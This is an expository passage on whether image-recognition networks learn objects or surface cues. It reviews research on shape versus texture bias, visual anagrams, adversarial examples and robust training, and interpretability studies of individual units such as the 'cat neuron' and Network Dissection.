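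Most of the 800 pictures were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the selection favoured that architecture and probably left out pictures with weak cues. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore mattered more than the results on the selected pictures suggested, although local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which a person might also recognise by their pattern.

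Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that detected bottle necks anywhere in a picture would look biased towards texture in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment and reliant on local shape in Burgert and colleagues'. The two sets of results are compatible if ResNet-50 uses small features of both texture and shape and makes little use of an object's overall outline.

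How much a network relies on texture also depends on the kind of pictures it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and aerial pictures and found that it relied more on colour for the medical pictures and more on texture for the aerial ones. Relying on texture is reasonable for aerial pictures, since a ploughed field has no characteristic outline.

### Images that people could not read

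Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both objects in each cue-conflict image, the one that supplied the shape and the one that supplied the texture. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The texture hid the shape in some images, and the shape dominated in others. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise.

This makes 50% the wrong baseline for judging how strongly people prefer shape. Suppose a viewer has the same 78% chance of recognising the shape and 42% chance of recognising the texture, and that recognising one does not affect the chance of recognising the other. The viewer has no preference, so they name whichever object they recognise and pick at random when they recognise both. They would recognise only the shape in 45% of images, only the texture in 9% and both in 33%. Splitting the last group equally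 gives 62% shape answers and 26% texture answers, which is a shape bias of 71%. People's actual shape bias of 96% is still much higher, so they do seem to prefer shape.

For the networks, the bigger problem is that the formula ignores so many of their answers. When convolutional networks could choose from all of their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Three quarters of their answers matched neither. Restricting the networks to the 16 categories raised the figures to 20% and 30%, partly because it replaced some of those other answers with ones that matched the shape or texture. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" makes the network appear to have recognised a cat.

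Shape bias is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. If one network recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, its shape bias is 80%. Another that recognises 80% and 20% gets the same score, although it is ten times better at both. A network's shape bias can also rise because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues therefore built a test that presents one cue at a time. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. People correctly identified 99% of the outlines and 87% of the textures.

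Each network ranks all its labels, and its score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct one, so ranking the correct label second scores a half. The table compares average scores with shape bias on the older images.

| Network | Shape bias | Score on outlines | Score on textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary and repainted pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
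| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The usual ResNet-50 was about equally good with either cue, even though it strongly favoured texture in the conflict images. The last network, which was trained on adversarial examples, had the highest shape bias in the table but did worse than the usual network on both outlines and textures. Its high shape bias therefore did not mean that it was better at recognising shapes.

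These scores have limits too, partly because outlines on a black background are the sort of unfamiliar image that Geirhos and colleagues had tried to avoid. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing categories with very distinctive shapes or textures, but ResNet-50's even scores may not extend to other categories. When they added less distinctive ones, the test no longer detected the effects of training it was designed to measure.

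Kim and colleagues agreed with Burgert and colleagues that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture, but they objected to the method. They noted that smoothing leaves some fine texture behind, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, and that the results are still ratios to each viewer's score on the unaltered pictures. The second objection matters little for the 800 pictures, because every viewer scored between 86% and 97% on the unaltered versions and dividing by that score changes the results only slightly.

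Kim and colleagues also compared the two methods on networks trained in different ways. They expected training meant to promote the use of shape, such as repainting, to increase the preference for shape. Their own test showed an increase, but the suppression method did not, and they counted this against the suppression method. This argument holds only if such training makes networks better at using shape, and a third kind of test casts doubt on that.

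### The same pieces in a different order

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from the same pieces. For example, the same sixteen squares show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network that registers which pieces are present but not where they are cannot distinguish the two pictures.

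Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with an image generator, a program that starts with random noise and gradually removes it, guided by a description. At each step, they had the program correct one arrangement of the squares to look more like a wolf and the other to look more like an elephant. They then moved the squares of the second arrangement back to their places in the first and combined the two corrections. After many steps, one arrangement looked like a wolf and the other like an elephant.

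A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. There are nine categories, so random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or about 1%. The reported scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests that there were 72 pairs and that differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The differences between networks were much larger than that. ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 17% of pairs. A transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of a picture directly, got 24% after training on ImageNet labels. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with captions, got 78%, although the two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The best networks came close to the human score. BagNets got between 1% and 6%, so a network could not do well on this test by looking at how neighbouring squares join up.

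Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained in ways known to raise shape bias, including on repainted pictures and on adversarial examples. Shape bias rose substantially, but scores on the anagrams hardly changed. Such training seems to make networks rely less on texture without making them much better at using the arrangement of parts. This weakens the assumption behind Kim and colleagues' comparison, although the networks trained on repainted pictures did better on the outlines in that study. Recognising an hourglass from its contour may require a different ability from telling a wolf from an elephant when both are made of the same pieces.

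To find out how DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer that had recognised 61% of pairs, used the arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted which parts of the picture it could compare. When they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. It barely changed when they allowed only distant patches instead. DINOv2 was therefore combining information across the picture, as recognising an overall shape requires.

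A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the anagrams look like paintings on a grey background and networks trained only on ImageNet have seen mostly photographs. The top networks had trained on much larger web collections, which probably included many paintings. This may explain part of their lead, much as varied training pictures explained most of CLIP's advantage on other unusual images.

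Doshi and colleagues have some evidence that style is not the whole explanation. They compared how similarly ResNet-50 represented different anagrams. Even in its last layer, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more alike than two wolves made from different ones, whereas in a high-scoring network the two wolves were more alike. All the pictures had the same painted style, so style cannot explain why ResNet-50 represented some pairs as more alike than others.

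### Training on what an infant sees

Newborns have blurred vision, see little colour and detect only strong contrasts. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting this way helps neural networks learn shapes. They collected measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. During training, they degraded the photographs to match, starting with a newborn's vision and ending with an adult's. They ran all the tests on undegraded images.

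A normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63% on photographs in 565 categories. With a mild version of the infant training, its shape bias rose to 70% and its accuracy to 65%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four points. The strongest version had a shape bias of 90%, slightly above the 88% for children aged four to six on the same images.

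Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier work had concentrated on. In a separate comparison, blur alone raised shape bias from 34% to 41%, contrast alone raised it to 73%, and all three together raised it to 85%. The contrast filter deletes the weaker waves in a picture, which carry much of the texture but little of the overall shape. Networks that received the stages in random order ended up with a lower shape bias.

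The contrast filter removes texture, so the higher shape bias could again come from neglecting texture. Lu and colleagues therefore added a test with pictures of landscapes and other scenes whose contents together form a simple shape. The normally trained ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 9% of the pictures, the one trained on repainted photographs in 14%, and the one with the strongest infant training in 36%. The vision-language models they tried all scored lower than 36%, including GPT-4o (15%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21%), which newer models have since replaced.

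This is better evidence that the network can use shape than its 90% shape bias, because the network could not identify the shape formed by the scenery just by ignoring the scenery. It also shows that a network with a nearly human shape bias can still be much worse than people at recognising shapes. People find these shapes easily, but the network missed almost two thirds of them.

### Preference, reliance and ability

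The experiments measured three things. Those with cue-conflict images tested which cue a network classifies by when shape and texture indicate different objects. Those that removed a cue from ordinary photographs tested how much the network relies on that cue. Those with outlines and anagrams tested whether the network can use shape when texture cannot identify the object.

A network can have a low shape bias and still be able to recognise objects by shape. A hypothetical network might answer from texture whenever it finds a familiar one and otherwise use the outline, with equal accuracy either way. On cue-conflict images it would always name the texture, so its shape bias would be 0%. But it would be just as accurate on photographs with the texture removed, and on outlines. Someone who saw only the shape bias would wrongly conclude that it could not use shape.

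The two papers with opposite titles can therefore both be right about what they measured. ResNet-50 with the usual training prefers texture in cue-conflict images, even after allowing for texture's unfair advantage in some of them. This preference does not show that the network needs texture to recognise most photographs, or that it cannot recognise an outline. Its clearest weakness is in using the overall arrangement of an object's parts, a weakness that several networks trained on larger collections have largely overcome.

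Preference tells us the least of the three about whether a network recognises objects, because photographs rarely show a cat with elephant skin. Doshi and colleagues tested how well the different scores correlate with other behaviour, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Across their networks, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.76 with a tendency to classify pictures by the object instead of the background, while shape bias had a correlation of only 0.32.

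## Do adversarial examples show that networks see only the surface?

Adversarial examples, which fool a network through changes people hardly notice, prove that the network's answer depends partly on patterns people ignore. But a network can use these patterns together with an object's shape, and some of the patterns turned out to recur reliably in the photographs. So the examples don't support many researchers' conclusion that networks had never learned the objects.

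### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and chose a wrong label for them, such as "ostrich". A program then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied.

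This surprised people who took test accuracy for understanding. A network could label new photographs that differed from its training photographs in nearly every pixel, so they were sure it could handle a near-copy of a photograph it already got right. Held-out tests could not have revealed the mistake, because changes as precise as these almost never occur by chance. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. Changes chosen by the search reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were less than a tenth as strong as the noise.

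Some altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to create them, including networks trained on different pictures. The rates were modest at first. Of the digits altered to fool one small network, 20% also fooled another with fewer units, and only 7% of those altered to fool the second network fooled the first. But stronger random noise fooled neither network, so the alterations worked on both because of something the networks had in common.

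### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples work because many tiny pixel changes add up. Suppose a network adds up pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and answers "panda" if the total is above 0. For a photograph of 10,000 pixels, the total is 3. An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004, about one brightness step, and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0004, but together they lower it by 4, to −1, so the network no longer answers "panda".

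| Pixels | Shift when every change pushes the same way | Typical shift when the directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.4 |

The shift in the middle column is the size of the change to each pixel, times the average size of the weights, times the number of pixels, so an attacker can cause a larger shift in a larger picture without making the change easier to see. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise has little effect.

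Designers build deep networks from largely linear parts because these are easier to train, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a shortcut for attacking a simple weighted sum should also work on deep networks. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved all the pixels one small step in the harmful direction. A network given an altered image of a panda labelled it a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When they used the same method on a simple weighted sum that distinguished 3s and 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The digit images have only 784 pixels, however, so each pixel had to change by a quarter of its full range, which was easy to see.

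Tanay and Griffin (2016) described the linear explanation as "generally accepted" but rejected it in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Later evidence suggests it is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that the path from a photograph to its adversarial version crossed more of these pieces than a path in a random direction. If the linear explanation were complete, both pictures should have been on the same piece. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear networks have not proved more robust.

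Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that such classifiers do not learn the true concepts behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks real on natural photographs but is exposed as fake on unnatural ones. Their own explanation gives little support to this conclusion, because it concerns how a network adds up evidence, whatever the evidence is. A network that summed evidence about ears and paws would also be vulnerable if it detected them by summing pixels.

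### Meaningless images with confident labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took the opposite approach, using images that showed no recognisable object. Their program made random changes to an image and kept those that made AlexNet more confident that the image belonged to some ImageNet category. They had hoped this would produce recognisable pictures.

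In one version, the program altered pixels independently and produced images that looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence was 22%, but for 45 of the 1,000 categories the program had produced static that AlexNet assigned to the category with at least 99% confidence. In another version, the program built images from regular patterns, and AlexNet's median confidence reached 88%, about as high as for real photographs.

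Many of the patterned images contained a fragment of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange against the blue of water. Removing some copies of a repeated fragment usually lowered the network's confidence slightly, even though a real fox, for example, has only one pair of ears. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. The later tests of ResNet-50 on shuffled pictures and visual anagrams agree with this.

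The high confidence is weaker evidence than it appears, because AlexNet had to give every image one of 1,000 labels and could not answer "none of these". Its confidence measured how much better one label fitted than the other 999. The label "baseball" can fit both a photograph of a baseball and a field of red stitches far better than any other label does. When Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling images and retrained the network, the median confidence that new patterned images could reach fell from 88% to 12%. The same method failed for a network that read digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

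### From "fooled" to "did not learn the object"

The argument that adversarial examples expose a lack of understanding can be written out as follows:

1. A change that people ignore can make a network misclassify a picture.
2. The change does not alter which object the picture shows.
3. A network that had learned to recognise the object would give both pictures the same label.
4. So the network has not learned the object, and relies on something that usually goes with it.

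Szegedy and colleagues established that tiny changes to an image can change a network's answer, and few people would dispute that a picture of a panda still shows a panda when its pixels change by one brightness step. The doubtful premise is that a network that had learned to recognise the object would give the same answer after such a change. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat 3 points for the cat's shape and 1 point for a fine pattern in the fur, and answers "dog" if the total is negative. An attacker who changes the pattern's score from 1 to −5 makes the network answer "dog", even though it still detects the cat's shape and gives it 3 points.

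The premise also requires a network to withstand the worst possible change to an image, which no ordinary test does. An attacker searches a huge number of possible changes to find it, much as Xiao and his co-authors searched for the most harmful background for each object. A network can fail on one such change and still have high accuracy on nearly all others.

Adversarial examples show that a network uses some feature of the image that people don't, or relies on it far more heavily, so it doesn't make the same mistakes as people. Whether the network is using a surface cue depends on what that feature is.

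### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the altered patterns carry real information about the categories. They called a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an attacker is allowed to make. A feature with a correlation of 0.6 is robust if an attacker can lower this by only 0.1. A feature with a correlation of 0.3 is useful but not robust if an attacker can lower this by 0.5, to −0.2, because it then points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards both features because it doesn't account for attackers.

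In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on altered photographs with labels that looked wrong. For example, they altered a picture of a cat until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, then added it to the new training set with the label "dog". If spread evenly across the picture, the change would come to about two brightness steps per pixel value. They trained the new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

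They chose the wrong labels in two ways. In one, they picked a label at random for each picture. In the other, they gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, so all the cats were labelled "dog". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad kinds of animal.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
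| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% right. The last row has the lowest scores but is the most informative. In those training pictures, every image that looked like a cat to a person was labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible cats would call ordinary cats dogs and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned the faint dog pattern that the alteration had added, and this pattern must also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs.

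This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns, so an alteration that exploits those patterns will fool them all. When Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures, those that learned more from the altered pictures were easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Objections to the experiment

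The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to check the result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each successfully repeated the main experiment. Goh thought the alterations might add traces of ordinary visible features. He found a small effect when the wrong labels were random, and no evidence of one when each category had a fixed wrong label.

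Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples therefore reflect only faults in a particular network. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They argued that fixing such faults would not remove the vulnerability as long as useful but fragile features remain.

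Eric Wallace showed that a new network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, if it trains on the misclassified pictures with their wrong labels. In reply, the team gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues settles little about surface cues, because a green background can count as both a useful feature in their sense and a surface cue in the usual sense. They tested their networks on held-out photographs from the same collections, so the faint patterns could include dataset bias, such as the traces of resizing that let networks identify a picture's source. The experiment doesn't show that the patterns networks associate with dogs in CIFAR-10 are features of dogs in general.

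The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another.

### Buckner on artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the debate wrongly assumed that a feature must be either signal or noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he adds a third category, artefacts, which help with prediction but come partly from the way an instrument processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the sun was, but its rings are not objects in the sky. The faint patterns could also be artefacts, produced by an interaction between the photographs and the network.

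The patterns in adversarial examples could also be real features that people can't perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet everyone expects emeralds found after that date to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. That is a reason to trust the similarities people notice, but it doesn't prove that no others are reliable. Buckner suggests that networks may have found some of the others, and that these might help in fields such as protein folding,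 where human intuition is poor.

He proposes several ways to find out which features are artefacts. Researchers could trace each kind to the design choices that produce it, check whether very different methods find the same feature, and test whether changing the feature in the world has the expected effects. The transfer between architectures is some evidence that the features aren't artefacts of one design, but it's weak because the image networks of 2019 had much in common and learned from the same photographs.

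Some adversarial alterations may contain shapes that people can recognise, obscured by quirks of the network that produced them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations that several networks produced for the same picture, and recognisable frog-like shapes emerged.

### Do the images affect people too?

If people also responded to the same patterns, it would be hard to argue that a network's response to them shows it failed to learn objects. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input to imitate the eye. They showed people each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat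 and dog. They had removed pet photographs with large lawns because nearly all of those showed dogs.

A drop in accuracy might only mean that the alterations made the pictures harder to see. So in some trials Elsayed and colleagues turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which degrades the picture about as much but should not suggest the other category. In other trials they offered only wrong answers, for example asking whether an aeroplane altered towards "dog" was a cat or a dog, to see if the alteration affected the choice. They concluded that the alterations influenced the 38 participants' choices.

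The result has a narrow scope. The alterations were large enough for people to notice, changing pixels by 32 brightness steps or more, compared with about one for the panda. With unlimited time, people still saw the original object. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later found that subtler alterations also biased people's choices. But a bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than labelling a panda a gibbon with 99% confidence.

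In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given to an adversarial image. The study first used 48 of the patterned images by Nguyen and colleagues, then images of static and images of altered digits.

| Task | People who agreed with the network more often than chance | Images with more agreement than chance |
|---|---|---|
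| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Choose from all 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| Find the static image that matches a label | 81% | 100% |
| Name the digit the network saw instead of the obvious one | 89% | 73% |

These percentages are the share of people who did better than guessing, not how often people chose the network's label. In the first task, they chose it 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The results were much the same when Zhou and Firestone offered the 48 labels and asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to predict the network's answer.

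Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed earlier data and ran five experiments. They found that people's agreement with the networks was weak and varied widely, and attributed what agreement there was to educated guesses. For example, if an image is orange and only one available label names an orange thing, people will choose that label. When several labels shared the image's obvious features, people seldom chose the network's. With the images and labels properly controlled, agreement fell almost to chance.

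Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this by making people choose between close alternatives, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. In that test, agreement with the network was above chance for fewer images, as one would expect if much of it came from colour and rough form. The two studies suggest that people can see some of the features that led to the network's label. They don't show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way, and a person who picks "bagel" for a golden blob doesn't believe it is a bagel.

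### Robust training

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. In 2014 this lowered one digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89% to 18%. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues reported that, under a stronger attack on CIFAR-10 images, a normally trained network classified none correctly and an adversarially trained one classified 71% correctly. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95% to 91%, presumably because the network could no longer use the fragile features.

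Progress since then has been slow. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. The best networks at the time were almost perfect on the unaltered pictures. People got only about 90% of the attacked images right, partly because the attack had changed some of these tiny pictures so much that they no longer showed the original object. A fair target is therefore below 100%, but the networks of 2024 were well short of it.

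Robust training makes some of what a network learns look more familiar to people. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists several studies in which people found the alterations that fool robust networks easier to interpret. In the *Distill* discussion, Reiichiro Nakano found that robust networks also produced better-looking style transfer. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that the developer decides what counts as a small change, and so builds a human idea of similarity into the training.

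Networks that resist adversarial examples may not recognise objects as people do. Adversarial training raised networks' shape bias but did not make them noticeably better at recognising outlines or visual anagrams. This training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, which it can do without learning how an object's parts fit together.

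## Do units inside the networks stand for objects?

If a network answers "dog" when shown a slightly altered photograph of a cat, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it still detected the cat's shape. Researchers have therefore looked at the units inside networks. Each unit performs one small calculation, and its output, called its activation, is high for some pictures and low for others. Some units respond strongly to faces, lamps or dogs, and at least one combines car parts according to their positions. These units are good evidence that networks can learn more than textures, but weaker evidence about what determines the networks' answers.

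### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on 10 million unlabelled frames, each 200 pixels square and taken from a different YouTube video. The network had nine layers and a billion adjustable weights, and it trained for three days on 1,000 computers with 16,000 processor cores in total. Training minimised the error in rebuilding each frame from the network's internal description of it, plus a penalty for descriptions with many active units.

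To look for a face unit, Le and colleagues gave the trained network 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest random objects from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 cut-offs, counted any activation above the cut-off as "face", and recorded the best accuracy. They then looked for cat-face and human-body units the same way.

| Rule for sorting the pictures | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
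|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Similarity to the best of 100,000 training patches | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

The cat neuron was right about ten percentage points more often than a rule that never answered "cat". Choosing the best unit after seeing all the scores inflates its score, but only slightly, because the untrained network had just as many units to choose from and its best one scored 66%.

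A more serious worry is that the faces and cats came from special collections and the other pictures from ImageNet. A unit could have raised its score by telling the collections apart, as the classifiers did in "Name That Dataset". This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the best unit did about as well on the body test, where all the pictures came from a single collection. Le and colleagues also retrained the network without the frames in which a program had detected a face, and the best score on faces fell to 72.5%, so the face unit had evidently needed faces to learn from.

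When the team presented the work in June 2012, the *New York Times* reported that the network had taught itself to recognise cats (Markoff, 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*). But the network had no output for "cat", and the researchers had found the unit by using 10,000 pictures already known to show cat faces. Jeff Dean, a co-author of the paper, said in the article that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat". The paper also describes the network as learning concepts, so the newspaper didn't make up the claim. Neither the article nor Google's own announcement (Dean and Ng, 2012, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*) gave the unit's score. The announcement compared the network to a "newborn brain".

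Both accounts also mixed the cat result with a separate one that used labels. Markoff wrote that the network had roughly doubled the previous accuracy on a test with 20,000 kinds of object. Accuracy had risen from 9.3% to 15.8% after further training on labelled ImageNet photographs. Without the earlier training on unlabelled images, the same network reached 13.6%, so that stage contributed 2.2 of the 6.5 points. Andrew Ng, another co-author, was more cautious than Dean. He told Markoff his gut feeling was that the field did not yet have the right algorithm.

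### The pictures that excite a unit most

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to collect the pictures that activate it most. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this for a network much like AlexNet, taking the top nine pictures for each unit. They then ran the network's steps approximately in reverse, from the unit's activation back to the pixels, to find which parts of each picture had produced it. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and many in the third responded to textures such as mesh. Some units in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth responded to whole objects such as keyboards.

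The nine pictures for one unit in the fifth layer had little in common, but the reversed activations marked the grass in the background. So the network had learned to detect grass, the sort of surface cue that critics worried about, in the same layer as its detectors for dogs.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across pictures to see when the network's answer changed. Covering the face of a Pomeranian photographed with a ball changed the answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the answer depended most on a wheel, so the most active unit need not be the one that matters most to the answer. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects rather than relying on the surroundings, but they illustrate this with only three photographs.

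Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found units that detect objects in a network trained only to recognise scenes. Its 2.4 million training photographs were labelled only by scene, using 205 categories such as "bedroom". For each unit, paid workers looked at the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, cropped to the area it responded to. They named the common theme and marked the pictures that didn't fit. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of these responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each of the six responding to a different kind of lamp.

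The network tended to have more units for objects that helped it identify scenes. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to a scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also removed one piece of a photograph after another until the network got the scene wrong. In photographs of bedrooms, the bed was among the last pieces left 87% of the time, and the wall 28%. The network apparently recognised beds and used them to recognise bedrooms. This could itself be a shortcut, since furniture shops have beds too.

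### Images made to excite a unit

Researchers can also synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit. A program starts with random noise and gradually changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without constraints, this tends to produce static, like some of the fooling images of Nguyen and his co-authors. The program therefore usually keeps neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. Le and colleagues used a version of this method to produce the cat face that appeared in the newspapers.

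Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published the best-known examples in a 2015 blog post, *Inceptionism*. When they synthesised images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arm was a surface cue, like the angler's fingers that helped a BagNet recognise a tench.

These images are good evidence that arms raised the network's score for "dumbbell", since the program kept only changes that raised that score. They don't show that the network needed the arms. To find out, someone would have to test the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor and of arms holding something else.

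### Matching units to labelled regions

With both methods, a person has to decide what the pictures have in common. The 2018 review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* calls this a major limitation because the people who judge the pictures are usually the ones who invented the method.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They assembled a collection of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials and labelled textures, scenes and colours, about 1,200 concepts in all. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the collection, and marked those positions. They then divided the area where the unit's marks overlapped a concept by the area that either covered. If this score was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for the concept.

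An invented case shows how strict this is. The collection has 100,000 squares. Lamps cover 1,000 of them, and a unit marks 500.

| Marked squares that show a lamp | Score | Counts as a lamp detector? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (what chance would give) | 5 ÷ 1,495 = 0.003 | No |
| 58 | 58 ÷ 1,442 = 0.040 | Just |
| 250 | 250 ÷ 1,250 = 0.20 | Yes |
| 500 | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50 | Yes |

A unit can count as a lamp detector even though almost nine tenths of the area it marks shows something other than a lamp. Its overlap with lamps is still about twelve times what chance would give. A "detector" here is therefore a unit that clearly tends to respond to a concept, though it may also respond to other things. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

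In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In an earlier layer, people labelled one unit "windows", while the method matched it to "chequered", a texture. Both labels fit the pictures, so the match does not show whether the unit detected windows or a pattern that windows often have.

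Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Szegedy and his co-authors had reported that such mixtures seemed just as meaningful as the units themselves. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to lamps, and someone replaces them with their sum and their difference. No information is lost, because the original values can be calculated from the new ones, but neither new unit corresponds to a single object. When Bau and colleagues randomly mixed all 256 units of a layer, again without losing information, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore tied many concepts to individual units rather than to arbitrary mixtures of them.

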